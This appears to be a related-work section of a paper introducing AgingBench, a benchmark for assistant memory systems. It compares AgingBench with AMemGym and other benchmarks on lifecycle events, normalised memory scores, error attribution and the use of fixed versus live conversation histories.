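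Testers may soon be able to add lifecycle events more easily. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating memory systems, lets a benchmark include scripted steps that call memory operations directly, clear the conversation or change the policy that governs the memory. The compaction tests by Chen and colleagues and Salle and colleagues also impose a change at a chosen point, but within one long task rather than between a user's sessions. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a benchmark in which the environment changes while the agent stays the same. Other studies besides AgingBench therefore now test lifecycle events, but none of these combines them with revised values, competing entries and repeated checkpoints in the way AgingBench does.

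### AMemGym and live conversations

The nearest earlier design is *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated user talks to the assistant while the test runs. The standard version follows 20 users through 11 periods, and a longer one through 21. Between periods, what the paper calls "life events", such as a new job, change some of the user's circumstances, but the assistant's model and memory system stay the same.

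After every period, the assistant answers the same ten multiple-choice questions about that user. One user asks for ideas for her monthly bridge gatherings, and the best answer depends on the size of the group and the guests' ages, both of which change. Cheng and colleagues separate memory from general ability with a normalised score:

$$S_{\text{memory}}=\frac{S-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{known}}-S_{\text{random}}}$$

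Here $S$ is the assistant's accuracy, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $S_{\text{known}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt states the user's current circumstances. All the models tested, which date from 2024 to early 2026, scored above 80% with that information. As the history grew, most fell below half that level, and some did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1-mini had a memory score of 0.20 when it read the conversation directly and 0.29 with the best of the memory systems built for the comparison.

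AMemGym also divides errors into writing, reading and use, but by questioning the assistant. If the assistant can state all the relevant circumstances and still picks the wrong advice, the error counts as a use error. If it can't, AMemGym uses its answers from around the time the user mentioned those circumstances to classify the error as writing or reading. This takes less work than building perfect evidence for every question, but it relies on the assistant's answers to reveal what the memory contains, whereas AgingBench uses a program to search the memory store directly.

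The main argument for live conversations is that an assistant's own replies become part of the history it has to remember. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving the same memory systems recorded conversations with GPT-4.1 instead of live ones. The system that had ranked first fell to fourth, and its score dropped from 0.291 to 0.253. Most other systems' scores changed less, but the scores were so close together that a small change could move a system several places. The order of models without a memory system changed less.

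This objection applies to AgingBench, which uses fixed histories. But it needs fixed histories to measure the effects of lifecycle events. If the assistant's replies shaped the conversation, replacing the model at session 30 would also change the later sessions, and the paired run would no longer isolate the replacement's effect on the memory.

AMemGym's conversations are also partly scripted. The facts that matter arrive in messages written in advance, and the simulated user is instructed not to reveal any of them in the rest of the chat. An assistant would gain nothing in either benchmark by asking the user about allergies before booking a restaurant.
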